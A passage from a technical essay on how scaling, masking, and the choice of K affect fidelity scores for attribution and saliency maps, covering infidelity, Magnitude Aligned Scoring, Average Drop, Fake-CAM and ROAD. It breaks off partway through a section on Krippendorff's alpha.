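*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (Yeh et al., 2019) introduced infidelity and showed that many existing attribution methods minimise it, each for a particular kind of perturbation. The maps those methods produce have a definite scale, so rescaling them moves them away from the minimum.

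A linear model with weights w makes the problem plain. The exact map is φ = w, and for a perturbation I it predicts Σᵢ wᵢIᵢ, which equals the observed change Δ = f(x) − f(x − I). Infidelity is 0. Multiplying the map by a number a turns the prediction into aΔ, so infidelity becomes

E[(aΔ − Δ)²] = (a − 1)² · E[Δ²]

Dividing the exact map by 10 (a = 0.1) gives a score of 0.81 times the mean squared output change. A map of zeros scores 1 times that amount, and multiplying the exact map by 10 gives 81 times. An exact map in the wrong units can therefore score far worse than a map of zeros.

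In the example, the choice of scaling changes which map has the lower infidelity. Map B's is lower on raw scores and after sum scaling, but after min-max or maximum-absolute scaling, map A's is about a quarter of map B's. Both of these methods set the highest score to 1, although the largest contribution is only 0.30. Map A has one high score and little else, so its scaled scores predict smaller output changes than map B's and overestimate the actual changes by less. This advantage doesn't reflect which features the maps mark as important. Even a map of zeros would do better than both here, with an infidelity of 0.018.

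The obvious repair is to multiply each map by whatever factor fits best before scoring it. Write P = Σᵢ φᵢIᵢ for the predicted change. Setting the derivative of E[(βP − Δ)²] with respect to β to zero gives

β = E[PΔ] / E[P²]

and the infidelity that remains is

E[Δ²] − E[PΔ]² / E[P²]

A positive factor applied to the map now cancels, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the last term equally. The example maps score 0.0052 and 0.0028, so map B is better regardless of which purely multiplicative scaling was applied first. Min-max scaling can still change the scores, because it can shift the map by an offset that β cannot undo.

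The fitted factor β can be negative, so a map with every sign reversed gets the original map's β multiplied by −1 and the same infidelity. Checking that β is positive catches this reversal. Fitting a separate β for each image, rather than one for the whole dataset, also hides whether the method gets the relative strength of different images right.

The definition that Shanklin and colleagues reproduce from Yeh and colleagues contains no such factor. The *Metrics* documentation for Captum, a library of attribution tools, lists a normalisation option for infidelity that is off by default. Quantus also leaves normalisation off, while the attribench library computes a normalising constant β for each method. A published infidelity value is hard to interpret without knowing which approach was used.

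Captum's documentation describes infidelity as a more computationally efficient and more general form of Sensitivity-n, a correlation test on sums of scores, but rescaling the scores does not change Sensitivity-n.

Raw maps can also have the wrong units. Suppose a feature has value 3 and weight 2, and removing it sets it to 0. The gradient is 2, the perturbation is 3, and their product is the correct output change of 6. Integrated gradients from a zero reference already gives 6, because it includes the multiplication by the input. Multiplying by the perturbation again predicts 18. Dividing the perturbation by the distance to the reference fixes this by reducing it from 3 to 1. Captum has a setting that distinguishes maps that already include the input from those that don't.

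### The same problem in eye-fixation prediction

Researchers who predict where people look in a picture also call their predictions saliency maps. These maps describe human gaze instead of a classifier's reasons, and can be compared with recorded eye movements. But here too, scores differ in which properties of a map affect them, and gaze researchers have studied the consequences for longer.

Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) compared eight scores in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a fixated pixel has higher saliency than one nobody looked at, so it depends only on how the map ranks pixels. Correlation and normalised scanpath saliency (NSS, the average standardised saliency at fixated pixels) stay the same if a constant is added to the map or the map is multiplied by a positive constant. Other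 scores, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL), first divide the map by its sum to make it a probability distribution.

Zeros in a map affect each group of scores differently. AUC counts a zero only as the lowest rank, while KL treats it as a prediction that nobody will look there. When Bylinskii and colleagues set a random quarter of the pixels with above-average values in the true fixation maps to 0, AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.85 and correlation from 1.00 to 0.85. KL, for which lower is better, rose from 0 to 2.55, worse than the 2.09 of a uniform map. They also found that adding a tiny constant to a map can improve its KL drastically. Top-K truncation of an attribution map also creates zeros, so the same caution would apply to any score that treats the map as a distribution.

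Until September 2014, the MIT Saliency Benchmark's organisers remapped every submission so that its scores followed a common distribution. They did this to remove differences in range, but it inflated some models' results and deflated others'. They then began scoring maps as submitted.

The AUC formula uses only the order of the scores, but an implementation may also depend on their values. Bylinskii and colleagues describe one version that uses every distinct score as a threshold, after adding a tiny random value to each pixel to break up large areas of equal scores. Another version uses fixed thresholds at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. With fixed thresholds, a rescaling that pushes most scores below 0.1 changes the result even though it preserves their order.

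File formats cause a similar loss. In *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017) rounded the predictions of six models to 256 levels, as an 8-bit image file does. AUC fell by 0.0003 for the weakest model, AIM, and by 0.0042 for the strongest, DeepGaze II. They think better models lose more because they give large areas very low scores, which all round to the lowest level. Spreading the scores evenly over the range before rounding cut every loss to 0.00004 or less.

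Saving an attribution map as an image before scoring it can affect its measured fidelity. If one pixel were a hundred times stronger than the rest, all the others would fall in the lowest three of 256 levels. Many would be tied, so the deletion curve would depend almost entirely on how the ties were broken.

Kümmerer and colleagues also showed that no single version of a map can do best on every score, even if it comes from the true distribution of fixations. DeepGaze II's predicted probabilities and a version with the values spread evenly rank locations in the same order and have the same AUC, 0.884, but NSS is 2.49 for the probabilities and 1.33 for the evenly spread version. The choice of version can also change which model ranks higher. With predicted probabilities, the model SalGAN scores 0.749 on correlation and DeepGaze II scores 0.733. With blurred probabilities, which suit correlation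 because the true maps are blurred too, DeepGaze II scores 0.807 and SalGAN scores 0.765.

One solution is to have each model predict a probability for every pixel, then use a fixed rule to derive the map that maximises the expected result on each score. When each score was computed on the map derived for it, DeepGaze II came first on all seven scores.

This solution transfers only partly to attribution. Fixation models can all predict the probability that a location is looked at, but attribution methods have no such common quantity. The principle that different scores need different versions of a map still applies. Infidelity should be computed from the raw attribution values in the method's own units, while a perturbation curve can use any version that keeps their order. The rule for deriving each version has to be fixed in advance, because choosing the transformation that scores best on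 the test images would be tuning on those images.

### Whether magnitude should count

Walker, Simon and colleagues, in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* (2024), criticise perturbation curves for depending only on the order of pixels. Adding a constant to every pixel's attribution turns a map with a clean background into one that marks the whole image as somewhat important, yet the insertion and deletion scores do not change. Walker and colleagues argue that a score should stay the same when attributions are multiplied by a constant, which preserves the ratio between two features, but should change when a constant is added, which alters that ratio.

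Their alternative, Magnitude Aligned Scoring, compares two curves. The model response is the usual perturbation curve, made monotonic and rescaled to run between 0 and 1. The density response at step k is the share of the map's total magnitude that belongs to the first k features:

DRₖ = Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ abs(φᵢ) / Σⱼ abs(φⱼ)

with features numbered in the order of insertion. The penalty at each step is the absolute difference between the two curves. The insertion version subtracts the average penalty from the area under the model response. The deletion version uses a falling density response and adds the penalty, because lower is better there.

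For one picture of a warplane, a variant of integrated gradients had a plain insertion score of 0.992 and guided backpropagation had 0.975. The integrated gradients map was noisy and had a penalty of 0.183, compared with 0.067 for guided backpropagation. Subtracting the penalties reversed the ranking, giving 0.809 for the integrated gradients variant and 0.908 for guided backpropagation. Walker and colleagues call this the expected result because the guided backpropagation map looks cleaner. But a clean appearance is closer to plausibility than to fidelity, so the example doesn't establish that the new ranking is correct.

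Three tests used two image datasets and two networks. In the first, constants of 5% to 50% of the maximum were added to the maps of 1,000 images from each dataset. The five existing scores did not change. Magnitude Aligned Scoring changed by 20.2 to 27.5 on a measure that compares the shift in the curve with the original area. This confirms that the score works as designed, but a different result was hardly possible.

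The second test measured how consistently a score ranks three attribution methods across images, where 1 means the same ranking every time. On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-101 network, consistency was 0.678 for the new deletion score and 0.378 for the ordinary one. For insertion, it was 0.634 for the new score and 0.479 for the ordinary one. The researchers chose the three methods because their maps look very different, and a score that always favoured the sparsest map would also be perfectly consistent.

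The third test changed the replacement value and measured how closely the new rankings agreed with the original ones. With random values, the agreement for deletion on the same network was 0.680 for the score that uses the density response, against 0.369 for the ordinary score. Part of this gain is automatic, because the density response depends only on the map and so stays the same whatever replaces the pixels.

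A more basic difficulty is that the penalty assumes that effects add up. Suppose a model returns the larger of two features, both equal to 1, with a reference of 0. The features are interchangeable, so the Shapley value gives each ½. Restoring either one raises the output to 1, but the density response is only ½, so the Shapley map gets a penalty. A map that gives all the credit to whichever feature comes first gets no insertion penalty. The deletion version penalises that map more heavily than the Shapley map, which is a reason to report both versions.

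Magnitude Aligned Scoring also depends on whether the maps have already been min-max scaled, because that step adds an offset. For the example maps, the insertion score without its final rescaling is 0.41 for A and 0.64 for B. After min-max scaling, the scores are 0.36 and 0.66. B still scores higher here, but the gap grows from 0.23 to 0.30 even though the underlying attributions are the same.

The case for order-only scores is strongest when the methods being compared measure different things. A gradient is an output change per unit of input, while an integrated-gradients score is a share of an output difference. Sarpong and Commey trace such differences to the choice of reference, path, perturbations and other assumptions behind each method. Testing whether the sizes in both maps match the same output curve favours the method whose units happen to suit the test, whereas the orders are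 at least comparable. The orders also differ enough to be worth comparing. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Closely related methods can look almost equal on order-only scores. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, proposed a variant of integrated gradients and tested it with three order-only scores (insertion, deletion and one based on accuracy). It beat the strongest competitor by an average of 0.44%, and the interquartile ranges of the two methods' scores overlapped substantially. It also improved agreement with object outlines by about 24% and stability under small input changes by a factor of about 47.

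Myana and colleagues attribute the contrast to their fidelity scores, which depend only on how features are ranked. A near-tie with one competitor, IDGI, is to be expected. At each point on the path, IDGI divides the change in output among the features in proportion to their squared gradients, while the new method uses an exponential function of the same squared gradients. Both functions increase with the squared gradient, so the two methods rank the features identically at any one point, and their rankings can differ only after summing over the whole path. But the near-tie does not show that rank-based scores missed a real gain in fidelity, because agreement with outlines and stability are different properties from fidelity. Rank-based scores can also differ substantially between the two methods. On a network called MobileNetV4, the new method scored 0.412 for insertion, against 0.283 for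 IDGI.

The main result in *FRInGe* also depends on the choice of fidelity score. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) test another variant of integrated gradients on six image networks. They report its clearest improvement on Magnitude Aligned Scoring and describe it as competitive on perturbation curves and infidelity. This evidence gives little reason to prefer the method for deciding which pixels to inspect first, but more reason if an attribution twice as high is read as twice the effect, provided that the maps kept their original zero.

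## Scoring the masked input with soft masks or top-K masks

One common masking score takes the negative logarithm of the model's output on the masked input:

S = −log F(E ∘ x)

Here E is the processed map, ∘ is feature-by-feature multiplication, and F is the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted for the whole input. S is 0.11 if that probability is 0.9 after masking, 0.69 if it is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01, so lower scores are better. On ImageNet, whose photographs are sorted into 1,000 classes, a model that gave every class the same probability would score 6.9.

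The logarithm gives failures a lot of weight when S is averaged over images. Suppose one method's masks give the class a probability of 0.5 on each of two images, while another's give it 0.99 on the first and 0.05 on the second. The second method has the higher average probability (0.52 against 0.50), but the first has the lower, and therefore better, average S (0.69 against 1.50).

### The original score cropped the image

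Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, proposed the forerunner of this score. They wanted to find the smallest region that is enough for the classifier to recognise the object. Their score takes the tightest rectangle around the salient region, cuts it out, stretches it to the model's input size and runs the model on it:

s(a, p) = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

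where a is the rectangle's share of the image area and p is the probability of the class. Halving the area lowers the score by 0.69, so a smaller crop is better only if the probability falls by less than half. Below 5% of the image, there is no further reward for shrinking it.

Dabkowski and Gal cropped images because a mask can add evidence as well as remove it. They showed that a mask could alter a photograph of a tabby cat almost imperceptibly and still stop the classifier from recognising the cat. They do use −log F for a masked image, but as one of four terms in the loss that trains their mask-producing network. The other three penalise ragged masks, large masks, and any probability the classifier still gives the class once the salient region is removed. Dabkowski and Gal filled the masked-out parts with blur, or with a random colour and noise, instead of black.

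The area penalty has a large effect on their results. With GoogLeNet on ImageNet, the whole image scored 1.366, the worst in the comparison. Their masking network scored 0.318, and boxes drawn by people scored 0.284. A centred box covering half the picture scored 0.645. Almost all of its advantage over the whole image came from its smaller area, which contributed log 0.5 = −0.693 to the score. The average of −log(p) was 1.338, barely better than for the whole image.

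### A map of all ones

Without an area penalty, a map of all ones gets close to the best possible score, even though it gives no information about the model. It leaves the input unchanged, so S is −log F(x). On a real network, a mask that hides evidence for a competing class may score slightly better.

Min-max scaling doesn't prevent this, because it leaves a map unchanged if one pixel is 0 and all the others are 1. It is undefined for a perfectly uniform map, where the formula becomes 0/0.

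Brightness also affects the comparison of ordinary maps, as the ten-feature example shows. The model's output on the whole input is 1. The exact map in the table consists of the true contributions, and every map except the two uniform ones is min-max scaled.

| Map | Mean mask value | Output, soft mask | Output divided by mean | Output, top-2 mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact map | 0.310 | 0.575 | 1.85 | 0.50 |
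| Map A | 0.175 | 0.354 | 2.02 | 0.50 |
| Map A, clipped at 2.0 | 0.550 | 0.621 | 1.13 | 0.50 |
| Map B | 0.500 | 0.731 | 1.46 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 everywhere | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.00 | Depends on ties |
| 1 everywhere | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | Depends on ties |

With soft masks, the model's output is much higher for map B than for map A. It is also higher for B than for the exact map, even though no map could describe this model more accurately. The exact map gives minor features low values, so soft masking dims them and the output falls.

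Clipping adds no information to map A, but it raises the map's score from 0.354 to 0.621 by brightening every feature except 1 and 3. The clipped map scores higher than the exact one. Even a uniform map of 0.5 scores higher than the unclipped map A.

With top-2 masks, brightness no longer affects the score, and map A scores 0.50 while map B scores 0.35. In this additive model, no map can score higher than the exact map at any fixed K, because the exact map keeps the K largest contributions.

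### From clipped maps to binary ones

Lu, Guo and colleagues used both kinds of mask in successive versions of the same work. *Robust Decoy-enhanced Saliency Maps* (2020) proposed computing a saliency map for each of many "decoys", copies of the input altered in ways that hardly change the network's intermediate values. A feature's final score is its highest score across the decoys minus its lowest. The method got its name in the published version, *DANCE* (2021).

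In the 2020 work, the researchers took absolute values, kept the largest across colour channels, clipped the outliers and rescaled the map to run from 0 to 1. They gave the 99th percentile as an example of a clipping limit. They objected to scaling without clipping because a few extreme scores would push all the others almost to 0, as feature 1 does in map A.

One 2020 version of the manuscript also dealt with the all-ones map by comparing each masked input with a uniformly dimmed one:

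S = −log [F(E ∘ x) / F(Ē ∘ x)]

where Ē is the mean value of the map, applied to every pixel. Any uniform map then scores 0, and a map has to beat even dimming of the same average strength to score below 0. In a test that varied the network layer used to build the decoys, the average scores were −0.11 for decoy-enhanced gradients, −0.18 for integrated gradients and −0.21 for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an input. These scores correspond to class outputs about 12%, 20% and 23% higher than with uniform dimming.

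The 2021 version instead used −log F(E ∘ x) with a binary map E, in which the top 20% of features are 1 and the rest are 0. This prevents outliers from setting the scale and maps from scoring well by having high values everywhere.

A soft mask uses the sizes of the scores, so it can show whether a feature with twice the score should get twice the weight. But its result also depends on the clipping limit and on how the network responds to dimmed images. A binary mask tests only whether the right features are in the top 20%. It is the better check on whether using decoys identifies more relevant pixels, because taking a range over many maps could also make the whole map brighter, which would improve the soft-mask result unless corrected for. However, a binary mask can't show whether the size of that range is meaningful.

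### The results at three values of K

The researchers ran the main fidelity test on ImageNet photographs with the VGG16 network, then repeated it with K at 10% and 40% of the features. The table gives the average change in S from adding decoys (negative values are improvements) and the p-value of a one-sided paired t-test.

| Saliency method | K = 10% | K = 20% | K = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | −0.87 (p = 0.034) | −1.61 (p = 0.014) | −3.26 (p < 0.001) |
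| Integrated gradients | −1.39 (p = 0.005) | −1.14 (p = 0.087) | −2.31 (p = 0.004) |
| SmoothGrad | −0.79 (p < 0.001) | −0.41 (p = 0.068) | −0.94 (p = 0.001) |

The researchers concluded that the results at 10% and 40% aligned with those at 20%. They do agree in direction, since all nine averages are negative, but the size of the improvement varies a lot. For the plain gradient, a change of −0.87 means that decoys multiplied the geometric mean of the class probability by 2.4, while a change of −3.26 means that they multiplied it by 26.

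The evidence is weakest at 20%, the setting used in the main test, where only the plain gradient's improvement has a p-value below 0.05. Judging by the reported means, standard deviations and p-values, the comparison also used only about 22 images.

A second comparison depends more heavily on K. To test whether the carefully constructed decoys were necessary, the researchers replaced them with copies of the image containing random noise. For integrated gradients, the decoys' advantage over noise was 0.79 at K = 10%, 0.06 at 20% and 1.87 at 40%. Someone who saw only the 20% result would conclude that noise worked just as well.

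Many of the masked images were also barely recognisable to the network. In another ten ImageNet examples, the plain gradient scored above 6.9 in nine, meaning that the model gave the class a lower probability than random guessing would. Adding decoys reduced this to four. In one of those four, the score improved from 8.76 to 7.79, as the probability rose from 0.016% to 0.041%. This is hardly evidence that the second map describes the model better, because both masks may have produced pictures unlike anything the network saw in training.

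A fixed K doesn't make masks equally legible, either. Gradient maps tend to select scattered pixels, while smooth patches are selected by Grad-CAM, which combines a late layer's activation maps using their gradients. On four example images, Grad-CAM scored below 1 on three and about 4.4 on the fourth, while a variant of integrated gradients scored between 1.55 and 11.06. Some of this gap may reflect better attribution, but connected patches also preserve shapes and textures that are lost when the selected pixels are scattered.

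The text examples show another way the score can become uninformative. The researchers printed five sentences from film reviews with scores for each method. Plain gradients scored 0.457 on four of them and 1.003 on a clearly negative one. These scores correspond to probabilities of 0.633 and 0.367, which add up to 1. The kept words probably gave the two-class model no useful information, so it returned the same default output each time, leaning towards "positive". If so, a useless mask gets a better score on a positive review than on a negative one.

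### Average Drop

The best-known soft-mask score for class activation maps is Average Drop, which comes from the work on Grad-CAM++, a modified Grad-CAM. It multiplies the image by the scaled map and measures the percentage fall in the output:

AD = 100 · max(0, y − o) / y, averaged over images

where y is the output for the whole image and o is the output for the masked one. Lower is better, and an increase in output counts as no drop. On a single image it ranks maps in the same order as S, except that it treats all increases alike.

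*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) prints the formula differently, with o, the score after masking, in the denominator. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 is then a drop of 200% instead of 67%. This may be a misprint, because the paper later uses the drop in a composite score that makes sense only if the drop stays below 100%.

Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, showed how easily a useless map can win on Average Drop. Their Fake-CAM sets every pixel to 1 except the top-left one, which it sets to 0. They tested it against real methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with six networks. Here are the results for two of the networks, together with the average value of each method's maps:

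| Method | Average Drop, VGG-16 | Mean map value, VGG-16 | Average Drop, ResNet-50 | Mean map value, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 66.42% | 15.65% | 32.99% | 22.24% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88% | 26.33% | 12.82% | 43.99% |
| Score-CAM | 26.13% | 20.27% | 8.61% | 42.05% |
| Fake-CAM | 0.15% | 100.00% | 0.38% | 100.00% |

Grad-CAM++'s Average Drop is less than half of Grad-CAM's on both networks, but its maps are also much brighter, so Average Drop alone can't show how much of the improvement comes from choosing better pixels. Brightness doesn't fully explain the scores, because Score-CAM, which weights activation maps by their effect on the model's confidence, has a smaller drop than Grad-CAM++ on VGG-16 even though its maps are dimmer.

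Papers often report Average Drop together with Average Increase, the share of images on which masking raises the model's confidence. Poppi and colleagues wrote that Fake-CAM beat the real methods on both scores for all six networks. Their results support this for Average Drop, but Score-CAM had the higher Average Increase on two networks, by 47.93% to 43.98% on ResNet-101 and by 47.70% to 42.43% on ResNeXt-101. Average Increase counts any rise in confidence, however small, so Fake-CAM's scores of 42% to 48% are about what one would expect if blacking out a corner pixel raised confidence almost as often as it lowered it.

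Both scores remained in use after this critique. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists them among the common measures of faithfulness for class activation maps. *JAFAR* (2025), which proposes a way to increase the resolution of a network's features, uses both in its evaluation.

Testing the inverted mask as well does not solve the problem. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) repeats the Fake-CAM critique, and one of its main scores is the drop in confidence when the image is multiplied by 1 − E. A good map should cause a large drop, because inverting it removes the important parts of the image. But inverting an all-ones map gives all zeros, which makes the image completely black, so the all-ones map also does very well on this test. In the additive example, the two tests contain the same information, since their outputs always add up to 1.

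### Penalising brightness

Poppi and colleagues' own solution was to combine three quantities in a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low. They called it ADCC:

ADCC = 3 / (1/Coherency + 1/(1 − Complexity) + 1/(1 − Average Drop))

Complexity is the mean value of the map. Coherency is the correlation between the map and a second map computed from the masked image, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Fake-CAM has a complexity of almost 1, so its ADCC was 0.01%, compared with 46% to 82% for the real methods. The penalty also changed the ranking of the real methods. On ResNeXt-50, Score-CAM had a far smaller Average Drop than Grad-CAM (7.20% versus 28.06%), but Grad-CAM had a slightly higher ADCC (76.09% versus 75.38%).

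Domeniconi and colleagues got around the penalty with a dimmer fake map called HalfCAM. It gives every pixel a value of 0.5, except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1, so min-max scaling leaves it unchanged. On 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, its Average Drop and ADCC were comparable with those of real methods. HalfCAM's complexity is 0.5, and its coherency is 1 because the map never changes. If halving the image's brightness causes a drop of 10%, ADCC is 3/(1 + 2 + 1.11) = 0.73. Real methods scored between 0.70 and 0.79 on the three ResNets that Poppi and colleagues tested.

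Domeniconi and colleagues therefore replaced Average Drop in the formula with ROAD, a score based on perturbation curves. ROAD replaces between 20% and 80% of the pixels with noisy values interpolated from their neighbours, starting once with the most relevant pixels and once with the least relevant, and averages the difference in output. Both ROAD and the new composite, ARCC, gave low scores to HalfCAM and the other trivial maps.

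To test the fidelity scores, they trained networks to recognise coloured shapes on busy backgrounds that carried no information about the class. They then measured how well each score correlated with the similarity between a map and the shape's true outline. ARCC had the highest correlation and Average Drop the lowest. On a second artificial dataset, of birds made from interchangeable parts, ARCC and ROAD were about equal, and Average Drop was again last. The first result may slightly favour ARCC, because the shapes are often small and ARCC gives higher scores to maps that mark a small area. The evidence against Average Drop is stronger, because it came last on both datasets.

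Another solution is to divide the output by the mean mask value, as in the fourth column of the ten-feature table. In this additive model, dividing by the output of the uniformly dimmed input gives exactly the same ratio, and giving all masks the same total produces the same ranking. Subtracting the logarithm of the area, as Dabkowski and Gal did, also produces that ranking if the mean mask value is used as the area and is above their 5% floor. Every uniform map gets a ratio of 1, and clipping now lowers map A's result from 2.02 to 1.13.

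But the ratio favours concentrated maps too strongly. Map A scores 2.02, higher than the exact map's 1.85, and a map that marks only feature 1 scores 3.0. The three proposals also stop being equivalent in a real network, because halving an image's brightness doesn't usually halve the output. Equal totals also require choosing how large the total should be. If the values in a 224 × 224 mask add up to 1, as they do after sum scaling, the average pixel keeps only 0.002% of its brightness and the network receives an almost black image.

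An area penalty also rewards maps for showing only the smallest region sufficient for classification. *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation* (2020) objects that Dabkowski and Gal's score would rate a map of a dog's face above a map of the whole dog, since the face is enough for classification. Its alternative score, the share of the map's total that falls inside a box around the object, measures plausibility more than fidelity. The objection still has some merit if the classifier uses both the face and the body but either would be enough, because Dabkowski and Gal's score then rewards a map for leaving out evidence that the model uses. They gave a similar example themselves, in which the smallest region that a classifier needed to recognise seals contained only one of the animals.

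Top-K masks don't require a penalty weight for area, but they discard the sizes of the scores, and the result depends on the choice of K. With K = 3, map A's mask gains feature 10 and reaches 0.51, while map B's gains feature 1 and reaches 0.65, so the ranking of the two maps reverses.

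## How the choice of K changes measured fidelity

Map A from the ten-feature example scores higher than map B as a binary mask when K = 2 (0.50 to 0.35) but lower when K = 4 (0.53 to 0.75). This happens because map A ranks the top two features correctly but orders the other eight backwards, while map B puts the first three in the wrong order and gets the rest right.

| Features kept (K) | Map A | Map B | Map A, average from 1 to K | Map B, average from 1 to K |
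|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.400 | 0.275 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.437 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.460 | 0.488 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.480 | 0.556 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.627 | 0.758 |

Removing the top K features from this additive model gives the same reversal, so the choice of K changes which map scores better. In the tests of decoy-enhanced maps, K changed only the size of the average improvement.

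### Averaging over K

AOPC, deletion and insertion average over many values of K instead of using one, but the result still depends on the range chosen. Map A has the higher average over K = 1 to 3 (0.437 against 0.400), while map B has the higher average over K = 1 to 4 (0.488 against 0.460). A map that scored higher at every K would have the higher average over any range, but when the curves cross, the ranking depends on which values of K are included.

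The spacing of the levels also affects the average. *ERASER*, a benchmark for text models by DeYoung and colleagues (2019), averages over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. A fixed set makes papers easier to compare, but four of the five levels are at or below 20%, so the average mostly reflects the top of the ranking. In a short text, rounding can also change which map scores higher. For ten features, the five levels come to 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. Rounding up gives K = 1, 1, 1, 2 and 5, and map A leads by 0.392 to 0.356. Rounding down gives K = 0, 0, 1, 2 and 5, and map B leads by 0.276 to 0.272.

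Fixing the output instead of K means choosing a target output, and that choice can also change which map needs fewer features. To reach an output of 0.5, map A needs two features and map B needs three. To reach 0.75, map A needs eight and map B needs four.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) treats the area under the insertion curve as an average of top-K masking scores over every possible K. It also states that a single order of the features is best at every K when the best set of K features always contains the best set of K − 1. The ten-feature model meets this condition because its best set is always the K largest contributions. But the condition concerns only the best possible map, and the scores of two imperfect maps can still cross as K changes, as they do for A and B.

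Averaging over every value of K for an image of 50,176 pixels would take 50,176 runs of the model. Møller and colleagues instead draw values of K at random, which gives the right average in expectation. If the model's output lies between 0 and 1, their bound guarantees an error below 0.05 with 95% probability after about 740 draws for one image, or below 0.1 after about 185. The bound is for the worst case, and errors partly cancel over many images. A study that uses ten or twenty evenly spaced levels assumes the curve is smooth between them.

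### Why curves cross

Redundant evidence can make a good map look bad at one K and good at the next. Suppose a model gets 0.6 of its output from P or Q, where either is enough, and the other 0.4 from R. Here is the output after removing or keeping the first one or two features in three different orders:

| Order | Remove 1 | Remove 2 | Keep 1 | Keep 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
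| R, P, Q | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| P, R, Q | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Lower outputs are better when features are removed, and higher outputs are better when they are kept. For removal, the order R, P, Q scores better than P, Q, R at K = 1 but worse at K = 2. For keeping, it scores worse at K = 1 but better at K = 2. The order P, R, Q is best for keeping at every K but has the worst average for removal. These differences can occur even when the map has no errors and the inputs are natural.

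Such redundancy is plausible in models that combine text and images. In *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) describe a film whose poster and plot summary both feature a piano. If a genre classifier can rely on either, hiding the piano on the poster may not change its prediction unless the word "piano" is also removed. They therefore score pairs of features, and count a pair as redundant if the better feature alone has nearly the same effect as both together. Removing the top-ranked pairs harmed performance more than removing as many randomly chosen pairs.

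When fidelity is averaged over several values of K, saturation gives some of those values more influence than others. A classifier usually turns an unbounded score into a probability, and the probability hardly changes while the score is high. In a two-class model, a fall in the score from 5 to 4 lowers the probability from 0.993 to 0.982, but a fall from 1 to 0 lowers it from 0.73 to 0.50. This can change the result of an average over values of K or images, although it can't change which map causes the larger fall at a single K on a single image.

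Suppose the score starts at 8. Removing 10% of the pixels lowers it to 4 with one map and 6 with another, and removing 20% lowers it to 0.5 and 0, respectively. The first map has the better deletion result because its average score is lower (2.25 against 3.0). If the scores are converted to probabilities with a sigmoid, the second map has the lower average (0.75 against 0.80), because the first map's advantage at 10% is between scores of 4 and 6, where the sigmoid is almost flat.

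Removing a large part of the input also damages it in ways that have little to do with the map. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) measured how accuracy falls when part of the input is masked. The accuracy of a ResNet classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, fell from 73.2% to 56.7% with 5% of the pixels set to zero, and to 41.8% with 10%. The accuracy of an LSTM, a type of network that reads text word by word, fell only from 82.5% to 79.8% on film-review sentences with 10% of the input masked. So K = 10% can be a much more severe test for one model than for another.

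The same percentage also selects very different numbers of features. The top 20% is about 10,000 pixels in a 224 × 224 image but two words in a ten-word sentence, and a mistake in one word matters far more than a mistake in one pixel. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues, 2026) used databases of 21 to 140 columns, so the top 5% would be one column in the smallest and seven in the largest. It compared rankings at percentages for large databases and at fixed counts for small ones. This keeps each comparison sensible, but results at "5%" and "five columns" shouldn't be averaged together. Stability scores that compare the top K features of two maps also require a choice between a percentage and a fixed count.

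### Removal order and the number of steps

Tomsett and colleagues examined these effects on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. They trained one convolutional network to 86% accuracy and scored maps for all 10,000 test images. The maps came from four methods: the size of the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, deep Taylor decomposition (which passes relevance back through the layers and gives only positive scores) and DeepSHAP. An edge detector and 100 random orders served as controls.

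They removed single pixels, up to 100 per image (9.8% of the total). In one version they replaced each pixel with the dataset mean, and in the other with a random colour. They ran both versions with the most relevant pixels removed first and with the least relevant removed first.

The two removal orders gave opposite rankings. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, the gradient multiplied by the input did best under mean replacement, and DeepSHAP did best under random colours. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, DeepSHAP came third and the gradient multiplied by the input came last. The edge detector doesn't use the network at all, so its high ranking is a serious reason to doubt the test.

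Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that edge-like maps give low scores to large areas of flat colour, and replacing those areas with the mean removes little that the classifier needs. The second is that replacing the pixels along an edge with the mean changes the contrast but leaves the outline visible, which makes edge-like maps look bad when the most relevant pixels are replaced first.

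The other cause is negative scores, which DeepSHAP and the gradient multiplied by the input both produce. A least-relevant-first test therefore begins with the pixels that supposedly count against the class. Removing them should raise the output, but the network already gave 59% of the images a probability above 0.99, which leaves almost no room for a rise. Both methods did worse than random removal in this test, but they did better than random on the 1,600 images with a probability of 0.8 or less.

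The researchers also asked whether a score ranks the methods in the same order on every image. They used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

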